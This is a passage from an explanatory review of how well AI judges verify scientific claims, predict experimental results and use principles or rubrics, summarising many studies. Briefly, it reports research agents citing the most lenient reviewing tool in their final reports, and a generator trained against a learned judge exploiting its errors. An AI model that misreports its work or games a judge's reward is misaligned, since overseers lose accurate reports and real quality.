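A narrower task is to decide whether a study supports what someone says about it. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested this on 84 false or misleading health claims, each of which cited a real study. Experts from the website Health Feedback had explained what was wrong with each claim. The models could call a claim correct or incorrect, or say that they had too little information. The table compares their verdicts from memory with their verdicts when they had the full study and detailed instructions:

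| Model | Accepts, from memory | Rejects, from memory | Accepts, with the study | Rejects, with the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.5% | 84.9% | 15.9% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.7% | 76.6% | 38.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8% | 82.1% | 23.8% | 73.4% |

All three models accepted more false claims when they were given the study. The existence of a real study may make a claim about it seem more credible. The models may also have memorized the public fact-checks and relied on them less when they had something else to read. The instructions also differed between the two conditions.

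The test contained no true claims, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. When GPT-5 was given the full study, detailed instructions raised its rejection rate from 32.5% to 74.6%. The test can't show whether the instructions made it better at separating true claims from false ones or just more likely to reject any claim.

An AI judge can correctly reject a claim for the wrong reason. Suppose an article claims that a drug cures an infection and cites an experiment on cells in a dish. The judge rejects the claim, saying that the study had too few patients. It is right to reject the claim, but the study had no patients, and the judge might accept the same claim if it cited a larger experiment on cells.

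Ghafoor and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct rejections by splitting each explanation into separate lines of reasoning. Each line linked the study's context and findings to a premise and then to a named fallacy, such as generalising too hastily. A line passed if it matched the expert's, or if it was true to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. Most lines differed from the expert's but passed. The share that failed was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude.

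An explanation can contain several lines of reasoning, so a verdict may still have support when one of them is faulty. The true failure rates may be higher, since the three models under test scored the relevance and sufficiency of the reasoning themselves. A single researcher checked whether each explanation was true to the study, and knew which model had written it.

### When retrieval helps and when it distracts

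In practice, a judge often has to find the relevant study first. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested this on 1,752 biomedical and health claims, which a judge had to label as supported, contradicted or unaddressed by the evidence. They gave judges the claim alone, the claim with abstracts retrieved from the medical database PubMed, or the claim with reference evidence that came with the test. The scores below, called macro-F1, combine precision and recall for each label and average the results, with 1 as the maximum:

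| Evidence | Language models giving only a label | Biomedical classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| With retrieved abstracts | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| With reference evidence | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The classifiers are smaller models trained to choose a label. Retrieved abstracts made them much worse and barely helped the language models, while the reference evidence helped both. Some of that evidence comes from news reports and expert guidance, which may state the verdict outright, so the last row could overstate how well the judges interpret research.

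Deka and Singh also measure how much of the possible benefit retrieval achieves for a single claim. If p is the probability that a judge gives to the right label:

share recovered = (p with retrieved text − p with claim alone) / (p with reference evidence − p with claim alone)

Suppose p is 40% with the claim alone and 80% with the reference evidence. Retrieved text that raises p to 50% recovers 25% of the benefit of the reference evidence. Text that lowers p to 20% recovers −50%, which means the judge would have done better with the claim alone.

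The search caused much of the trouble. When the researchers knew which PubMed paper a claim came from, the search returned that paper in its top ten results only 22% of the time. Retrieval helped judges assess claims based on PubMed abstracts but often distracted them when they assessed broader public-health claims. An abstract can be accurate and on the right subject without addressing the claim, so a judge that treats every related abstract as support will accept too many claims.

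### A supported claim can still be false

Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* includes a chemistry example of the difference between a claim being supported by its source and being true. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using an AI model to predict boiling points, and its predictions kept disagreeing with a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found errors in the database. Some modern reference works had also copied inaccurate measurements from century-old studies.

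Suppose a new paper takes one of those inaccurate boiling points from a reference work. A judge that compares the two will correctly find that the source supports the paper. It would reach the same verdict if it followed the citation back to the original study, because the mistake was in the measurement. To catch the error, the judge needs independent evidence, such as another measurement, and some claims have no such evidence until someone does the experiment.

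A true statement can also have a citation that doesn't support it. For example, a statement about a drug may cite a study that tested a different dose. The judge should then reject the citation without concluding that the statement is false. If the judge returns only "incorrect", readers can't tell whether it rejected the citation or the statement.

### Did anyone compare finding errors with avoiding them?

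SPOT, the PAT study, SAI's audit and the two studies of health claims tested how well judges verify work, but not how well they produce correct work on the same items. None of them can therefore show a generation–verification gap by itself. For example, a model that finds 90% of the errors in other people's proofs might also avoid 90% of such errors when writing its own, in which case there would be no gap.

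Bianchi and colleagues came closer by asking the checker to repair mistakes it had found. It proposed repairs for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of the repairs were correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed repairs, the figure given in the study, but 65% of all 240 mistakes. The checker could therefore recognise some mistakes that it could not correct. These results overstate the advantage of checking over correcting, because the researchers left out every mistake the checker had missed, and the checker had instructions to decline repairs that would need substantial rewriting.

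Two studies observed AI agents both writing and checking research. In one, the preprint *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. They checked work reliably when they could run the code, but produced few new ideas. That fits the premise that verification is easier than generation, but having a new idea is a higher standard than writing a correct paper, so the comparison doesn't measure the size of any gap.

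The other study, reported in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, was much smaller. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then rejected the results. The agents had used a second agent and several outside tools to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. In ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance, though it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The agents mostly failed to fix the problems. When the outside tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

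## What can a judge know when only an experiment can settle the claim?

Unlike a proof, a paper about a new experiment only describes what happened, and the description might have been just as plausible if the result had been the opposite. This is the main reason to doubt that verification is easier than generation in open-ended science. A judge without new data has to predict the experiment's result, and the generator could have made the same prediction.

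### What a reader can check in a drug trial

Suppose a paper claims that a new drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital. Of 1,000 patients who took the drug, 150 went into hospital within a year, compared with 200 of 1,000 who took a placebo. A judge can check the arithmetic, which gives a difference of five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 8.3. It can also check the design, including whether the researchers assigned patients to the groups at random, and compare the result with other trials of similar drugs.

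If someone had swapped the two totals, the arithmetic and the design would look just as sound. Only the comparison with other trials might raise suspicion, and that comparison amounts to predicting the result from earlier ones.

Reported trial data are still evidence if the judge has reason to believe the trial took place. Suppose one in ten drugs of a certain kind works, and a trial gives a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. Of 1,000 such drugs, 80 that work and 45 that don't would test positive, so a drug that tests positive has a 64% chance of working. But if a generator proposes a drug without a trial, the judge's estimate should stay at 10% unless it knows something more about that drug. The argument that verification becomes prediction is therefore strongest for hypotheses and research plans, and weaker for papers with trustworthy data.

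### Choosing between real and altered results

BrainBench is an early test of whether models can make such predictions. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built it from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts and described it in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They changed the results in each abstract, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases", but kept the background and methods. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the original from the two versions. On 200 pairs, the models averaged 81.4% correct and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Counting only the answers of people who rated their expertise on an item in the top fifth raised the human score to 66.2%.

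One of the researchers' checks for memorised abstracts looked for text that a model predicted well even though an ordinary compression program could not shorten it much. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign of memorisation, but the abstracts did not. This check is weak, because articles that some models had certainly been trained on gave much the same results as articles they hadn't. Better evidence is that a small model also beat the experts after the researchers trained it from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items.

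The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have used the rest of the abstract. But authors write the background of an abstract after they know the results and may frame it to lead up to them, which would give the models a hint about the results that a judge doesn't have when nobody has run the experiment.

Models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, according to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024). A high score therefore doesn't require reading anything like the way a scientist does. It may come from statistical patterns that link methods to results, and those patterns can still be useful evidence about what an experiment will find.

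### Predicting results in the natural sciences

The models do far worse on *SciPredict*, which has 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Web search was turned off so that the models couldn't look up the results. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a written prediction or a number within an acceptable range. The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20%.

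The experts were much better than the models at judging which questions they could answer without doing the experiment. Both rated how feasible this was for each question. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

Keeping only the experts' answers to the most feasible questions would raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. This would show which questions need an experiment, though it would not improve any single answer. The models' own ratings would not help with this, although the models did better on the questions that the experts considered feasible.

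BrainBench gave a more favourable result: its models were more often right when they were more confident. The results may differ because the studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the models gave to each text, whereas the *SciPredict* models had to state it in words or ratings. AI judges that report a confidence score usually state it as the *SciPredict* models did.

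### Forecasting AI experiments

Predictions are convenient to test in machine learning because researchers can measure results on standard benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas from the same paper and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. One pair, for example, might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool that searched older papers, it scored 77% on 1,585 pairs. Each of those pairs included at least one idea newer than the model's original training data.

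Wen and colleagues describe untrained models as no better than chance, but their scoring was strict. Each model judged every pair of ideas twice, with the order swapped, and got no credit if its two answers disagreed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% doesn't show that a model had no ability to judge the ideas.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 29 times, while a majority vote of five experts was right 22 times. The best expert on each topic would have been right 27 times, but the researchers chose those experts by their scores on these same pairs. The system's lead over ordinary experts is encouraging, but the test is small.

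Several controls suggest that the system had not simply learned what a successful paper looks like. Its accuracy depended little on which idea was newer, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. It also scored 63.6% on ideas from an unpublished set of 35 projects, which it could not have memorised. Its 77% on published papers is well above that, and may overstate how well it would judge new proposals.

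The training supplied results from thousands of experiments that other people had already run. In contrast, training GPT-4.1 to write out its own reasoning before each prediction left it near 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that eight-billion-parameter models could beat frontier models after training on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Access to past results can therefore give a judge an advantage, but developers could train the generator on the same results.

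Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested current models on a harder version of the task. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions for eight old machine-learning competitions. The researchers asked for changes that would improve the score in half of the cases, and for plausible changes that would worsen it in the other half. Five models then saw each idea, with the code that implemented it, and predicted the new score. In the table, R² measures how closely the predicted changes followed the real ones, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line:

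| Model | R² | Direction predicted correctly | Its own ideas for improvement that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 52% |

The last two columns come close to measuring verification and generation together. Subtracting one from the other would give a gap of 17 points for Kimi K3, 14 for GPT-6 Astra and −10 for Claude Fable 5.1. But the columns cover different ideas, since the predictions also included other models' proposals and changes meant to do harm. A generator can also propose only what it is sure of, whereas a judge has to assess whatever it receives.

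Even imperfect predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first. Under a simple statistical model, if gains are measured relative to the average idea, the idea a judge ranks highest achieves a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain. This fraction is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the predictions can help set priorities but can't replace the experiments.

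All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues cite a study in which models overestimated effects in social science experiments, so a correction that works in one field may make predictions worse in another.

### Better than chance, but better than the generator?

A judge can predict experimental results well above chance and still be no help in choosing among a generator's hypotheses. Suppose a generator proposes 100 hypotheses, each with a 30% chance of being true given all the information the generator has. A judge that has the same information and uses it equally well will also give each hypothesis 30%. It has no basis for preferring one to another, so its verifier gain is zero. The same judge might do well on BrainBench, where people wrote the false results and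 many of them may be results the generator would never have proposed.

BrainBench's scoring makes the overlap between judge and generator unusually clear. Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models for a verdict. They calculated the perplexity of each abstract, which measures how surprising a model finds the text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it)

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, so the model in effect chose the result it was more likely to generate.

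A judge that simply picks the likelier result can still appear to show a generation–verification gap. Suppose a model gives one result a 60% chance and the opposite result 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A judge that always picks the likelier result will be right 60% of the time, but the model could also reach 60% by always writing the likelier result.

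A judge adds more if it uses knowledge the generator didn't use. In *SciPredict*, models did better when the researchers reminded them of relevant facts, including facts they already knew, but their accuracy usually fell when they wrote their own background notes. In the study of machine-learning experiments, longer reasoning helped the strongest models, raising Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. The judge might lose part of this advantage if a developer had the generator reason for longer before proposing anything.

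Using a judge from another developer may not help much with the hardest questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes a test of 1,125 questions from real research projects. In chemistry and physics, the errors of the best models from four developers had correlations above 0.8. All four models were wrong 40% of the time on one set of questions about the properties of certain metal compounds. These models are no longer the latest.

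Bansal and colleagues describe a generator and a judge making the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra had to propose a plausible change that would make a program worse at identifying dog breeds. It suggested a tenfold increase in the penalty that keeps the program's parameters small. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge, predicted that this would lower the program's score by 1.29 standard deviations. When GPT-6 Astra made the change and trained the program, the score rose by one standard deviation.

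A judge that rewards predictability can reject valuable discoveries because they are hard to predict. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might not pursue studies when a model predicts a different result from the one they expect. Dropping the study will sometimes save them wasted work, but sometimes the model's prediction will repeat an error in the literature that their experiment would have exposed.

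### Research ideas before and after the work

People also find it hard to judge research before anyone has done it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with ideas about language processing that experts had already scored, some from researchers and others from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Both rounds used a scale from 1 to 10:

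| Ideas | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 from the AI system | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 19 from researchers | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI system's ideas had scored significantly higher than the researchers' ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores fell much further afterwards. They ended up below the researchers' ideas, although with so few projects this difference could be chance. The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Reviewers thought both groups of ideas had been carried out about equally faithfully, so careless work on the AI system's ideas probably doesn't explain the fall.

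The judges in both rounds were people, so this does not directly test AI judges. But an AI judge that agreed perfectly with the first reviewers would have rated the AI system's ideas more than a point higher for effectiveness than the later reviewers did. The later scores are also opinions, but the reviewers who gave them had seen experimental results. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor test of a judge of research plans, though developers often use it.

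*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the study of two unpublished papers described earlier, used the papers' original authors as judges. They had an advantage over ordinary reviewers because they had already studied the questions and knew something about the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

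The result shows the limits of checking that code runs, because a program can do exactly what its author intended and still not answer the question. But two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and the original authors may have favored their own approach.

### Experiments as verifiers

People who think the gap can survive in open-ended science have a good reply, which is to let the judge run the experiment. The invented heart-failure trial has a true acceptance rate of 80% and a false acceptance rate of 5%, so a positive result raises the chance that a drug works from 10% to 64%, a verifier gain of 54 points. The trial can be wrong, but its errors come from chance, the patients and the measurements rather than from texts that both the generator and an AI judge have read.

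Machines have been testing hypotheses by experiment for some time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast. Adam started with competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A later robot, Eve, applied a similar loop to the early stages of drug discovery. Systems like Eve, now called self-driving laboratories, use the results of one set of experiments to choose the next.

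King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Repeating the yeast experiments could show whether Adam's findings are true, but not whether Adam deserves the credit, which depends on how much of the work its designers did.

Feedback from experiments can also make up for weak predictions. In the research projects that The Decoder describes, three leading models did badly on questions about transition metal compounds. Yet when they could propose compounds, see results and try again, they found the best ones among millions of possibilities. In contrast, models scored well on questions about planning how to make a molecule but proposed routes that didn't work.

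An experiment can also give the wrong answer. If a second, independent trial of the heart-failure drug is also positive, the chance that the drug works rises to about 97%. But requiring two positive trials would reject 36% of the drugs that work. The second trial would also add little if both relied on the same faulty hospital records. King points out that nature, unlike a human opponent, doesn't try to deceive anyone, but observations can still be noisy.

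Software experiments have their own measurement errors. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they can't tell how much of each change was due to chance. When they had two models separately implement the same 66 ideas, the results for 58 of them were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Some of the larger differences arose because a model had set its own time limit and stopped training too early, so those experiments tested the implementation and gave little evidence about the idea.

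The main obstacle is the time experiments take. The machine-learning experiments in that study had a limit of 15 minutes each, while the projects run by Si and colleagues took more than 100 hours of a researcher's time. A trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, however fast the generator is.

An imperfect judge is useful when there are more ideas than anyone can test. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work, and enough money for 100 trials, which pass 80% of the drugs that work. Choosing at random would include about ten drugs that work, and eight of them would pass. Suppose instead that an AI judge first accepts 60% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A quarter of the drugs it accepts will work, so 100 trials of those drugs will include about 25 that work, and 20 of them will pass, more than double the number from choosing at random.

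In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to propose changes to the way small language models are built and trained. Testing one proposal could take about 45 hours on a B200, a powerful AI chip, and they estimated that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would cost more than $16 million. They therefore had another model, GPT-6-sol, predict how much each proposal would help, using the results of 100 real experiments as a guide. The generator was rewarded according to these predictions.

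With only those 100 results, the predictions got worse as training went on. When GPT-6-sol compared two of the generator's proposals, it picked the better one 72% of the time at first but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing. GPT-6-sol had predicted that a change to the training method would help one model, but the change did harm. The share of the generator's proposals for that model that included the change rose from 30% to 79%.

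The remedy was to test the proposals that GPT-6-sol rated most highly and add the results to its prompt. Wrongly accepting these proposals does the most damage, because training is about to make them more common. After the first round of tests, the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. With further rounds, GPT-6-sol still picked the better proposal 61% of the time at the end of training. The main version of the method used 200 real experiments, and producing its training data cost about $40,000. When the same number of experiments was spent on randomly chosen proposals instead, the resulting generator's proposals improved autoregressive models, which write one word at a time, by about a third less.

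## Do written principles and rubrics give the judge an advantage, and does it survive training?

Experiments like those that corrected GPT-6-sol's predictions are expensive, so developers more often give a judge written principles or a rubric. Either can make the judge check for a mistake it would otherwise miss. They help much less when the judge lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake. A generator trained against the judge may also learn to satisfy the instructions without doing better science.

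### How principles become preference labels

Constitutional AI, a method Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with a model that will answer harmful requests. In the first stage, the model criticises its own answer using a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage produces the preference labels. The generator writes two answers to each request. Another model, the judge, receives the request, both answers and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" as the answer that fits the principle better. If "A" gets 0.6 and "B" gets 0.2, with the rest going to other words, dividing each by their total of 0.8 gives a label of 75% for A and 25% for B. The developers train a preference model to predict these labels, then reward the generator for answers that the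 preference model scores highly.

The principles concerned harm, and the labels for helpfulness still came from people. The evaluation relied mainly on crowdworkers comparing answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. A judge can usually tell just by reading an answer that it explains how to build a weapon, but it can't tell that way whether a boiling point is right. Success on harmlessness is therefore little evidence that principles help a judge assess scientific claims.

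### Judges that write their own principles

A fixed list of principles can't anticipate every question. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to write its own principles for each question, which they call self-principled critique tuning. The judge reads the question and the candidate answers, writes principles that suit them, critiques each answer against those principles, and scores it from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labelled as best, and −1 otherwise. The labels came from existing preference datasets and from mathematics problems with known answers.

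The judge can also repeat the process with new principles each time and add up the scores. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one attempt to 71.0% with 32, and to 72.8% when another model, trained to recognise sound critiques, discarded the worse half of the attempts.

An early experiment suggests that models struggle to write good principles without such training. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. This filter requires knowing the correct verdicts, so a developer could not use it on an open question.

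### Principles direct attention but don't supply facts

A paper might report giving a 70-kilogram adult a drug at 2 milligrams per kilogram, for a total dose of 14 milligrams. A principle about checking units and totals would lead a judge to multiply the numbers and get 140. A principle about controls might lead it to notice that the study had no untreated group, and one about citations would lead it to check the reference list. Each principle prompts the judge to make a check it was already able to make.

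If the paper calls 2 milligrams per kilogram a safe dose when the real limit is 0.2, the principle "Check that every dose is safe" prompts the judge to recall the limit, but the judge may not know it. Without the principle, it might accept 70% of claims about safe doses, whether they are true or false. The principle might make it stricter, so that it accepts only 40% of each, but the verifier gain would still be zero.

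Liu and colleagues tested their judge on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, to questions with known answers. The questions came from five benchmarks, including GPQA, and guessing would score 50%:

| What the judge used | All five benchmarks | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 58.2% | Not reported |
| Its own principles | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| Its own principles, 32 attempts | 60.4% | 56.0% |
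| Its own principles and the correct answer | 91.6% | 99.8% |

On GPQA, principles raised the judge's accuracy by 1.6 points, and adding the correct answer raised it by another 32. The judge did little better than chance until it had the answer, after which it only had to compare two texts. Principles helped more on Reward Bench, which also covers chat and safety, raising accuracy from 82.0% to 86.0%.

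A model trained on the same kind of data to give only a score, with no principles or critique, did better than the principled judge on the questions with known answers (66.7%) but worse on average across the four benchmarks. The judge was a fairly small, older model. A current model knows more science and would probably start from a higher score, leaving less room for the correct answer to improve it.

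### Expert rubrics and model-written rubrics

Rubrics written by people make a much larger difference than these principles did. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Each rubric has between two and ten yes/no items. The researchers then gave the same judges no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves, or the human one:

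| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The scores without a rubric are low partly because the researchers looked for difficult pairs, including ones in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Just under a quarter of the pairs concern STEM subjects. On those, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.0% with no rubric, 55.6% with its own rubric, and 89.2% with a human-written one.

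The models' rubrics often left out important requirements. Depending on the method, they contained between 26% and 54% of the requirements in the human rubrics. One user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that had assumed 3%. A judge of science could similarly check a dose calculation but miss that the paper never gives the patients' weight.

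Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but rose from 75.4% to 85.3% when the number of human-written rubric items increased from two to eight.

An expert rubric can direct the judge's attention, and it can also supply facts. For the question about two quantum states, an expert might write "The energy difference must be well above 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts", which gives the judge most of the answer. The human rubrics could therefore have helped in either way.

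Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, provide some evidence that attention mattered more on these pairs. They built a bank of general criteria that a judge can reuse across questions. A model looked at pairs of answers that people had already compared and proposed criteria that would tell the better answer from the worse. The system learned which criteria to apply to which questions and how much weight to give each one. It then looked for pairs that it still got wrong or nearly wrong, wrote new answers that were plausible but inferior, and added criteria to catch them. The score for one answer against another is:

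F = Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ

Here αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the question, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ runs from −1.25 to 1.25 depending on which answer the judge prefers on that criterion. Suppose correct units (w = 2) and clear layout (w = 0.4) are equally relevant, each with α = 0.5. If the first answer wins fully on units and loses fully on layout, F is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, and the first answer wins overall.

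The table compares the learned criteria with other rubrics:

| Judge | Rubric | STEM | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 65.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 60.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Its own | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Learned criteria | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Human | 83.6% | 83.1% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on STEM with a rubric it wrote itself than with no rubric. The learned criteria worked nearly as well as the human rubrics, even though a reusable criterion can contain few facts about any particular question. So the judge seems to have known much of what it needed to know for these pairs but looked at the wrong things.

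This doesn't contradict the result on GPQA, because the labels in *RubricBench* record which answer people preferred, and people can prefer a false answer. Some of the benchmark's pairs also come from HelpSteer3, which Sun and colleagues used for training. They removed overlapping text, but their system could still have learned the preferences of the people who labelled HelpSteer3.

### Agreement with experts on research tasks

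*ResearchQA* (2025) compares judges with experts on longer answers to scholarly questions in 75 fields, using rubrics drawn from survey articles. Adding the rubrics brought every judge's preferences between answers closer to the experts'. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

*FrontierFinance* (2026) found that giving a judge a rubric raised the correlation between its scores and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627. The comparison may overstate the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the judge that had no rubric. The study also covered finance rather than science.

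A judge can still misapply a good rubric. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with people's on whether long research reports met its criteria. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was between 0.72 and 0.76 for yes/no verdicts, at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. Allowing the judges to give partial credit lowered agreement by about 20 points.

Who writes the rubric also matters. *RubricRAG* (2026) found correlations of only 0.331 to 0.545 between scores based on model-written rubrics and scores based on human-written ones. The best results came from giving the model human-written rubrics for similar questions as examples.

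It is easier to make a judge consistent than accurate. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave matching verdicts on 97.2% of criteria when it graded the same answers eight times. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people. Developers who use agreement among judges to decide whether a rubric has improved could therefore be misled.

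### Giving the judge information that the generator lacks

Developers can supply facts the judge lacks by giving it a reference answer, a rubric drawn from a finished paper, a search tool, or a program that runs code. This gives the judge an advantage only while the generator lacks the same information. If both can search the same papers, the advantage may disappear, though the generator's answers may improve.

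Reference answers and rubrics from papers also depend on somebody having done the research, so they can help train a judge on old questions but can't help it judge a new hypothesis. The judge can still search and run code, but an abstract can distract it, as happened in the tests on health claims, and a program that runs correctly may not answer the scientific question.

A rubric drawn from one solution can also favour that solution. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote a missing section of a paper, and judges compared its version with the human original. Rubrics written with the original in view separated the two versions more clearly, as expected, because seeing the original biases a rubric towards it. A model that solved the problem in a different but equally good way could lose marks.

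Weak judges could not tell expert writing from the model's, even with good rubrics. A judge has to understand the extra information to benefit from it.

### Rubric rewards for research plans

Goel and colleagues used this kind of extra information to train a model to write research plans. Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and described up to three insights that were new to it. For each insight, it wrote a research goal, 15 requirements for a valid plan and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then trimmed the requirements and kept the best example from each paper. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Its requirements included full automation, which the goal stated, and deciding when to stop revising by comparing successive versions, which it did not.

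The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans written before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts considered each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the comparisons, and where all three agreed, it won 31 times and lost twice. Its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The results varied by criterion:

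| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible | 36.4% |

The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. This is good evidence that the rubrics were sensible and that training improved the plans in the experts' judgment. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting how well they would work, and predictions of this kind proved unreliable in the study by Si and colleagues.

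AI judges also agreed only weakly with the experts on individual plans. When three leading models followed the same grading instructions, their majority verdict had an agreement score of 0.297 with the experts' verdict, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Goel and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a smaller model with four billion parameters. Before training, its plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. Training with both the rubrics and the seven general guidelines raised this to 29.7%, compared with 20.9% for the guidelines alone and 19.8% for the rubrics alone. Both seem to help, but Claude also used both when grading, which favours a model trained on both.

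### What an imperfect judge gains from selection

Malireddy and Karmakar calculate how much a developer gains by choosing the output that an imperfect judge scores highest. They assume that the judge's scores and the outputs' true quality follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with correlation ρ. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages:

true quality = ρ × judge's score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

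The noise has nothing to do with the score, so choosing by score leaves its average at zero. The expected gain is therefore:

gain = ρ × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

A judge with ρ = 0.5 achieves half the gain of a perfect judge at every N:

| Number of outputs (N) | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) | Judge with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
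| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

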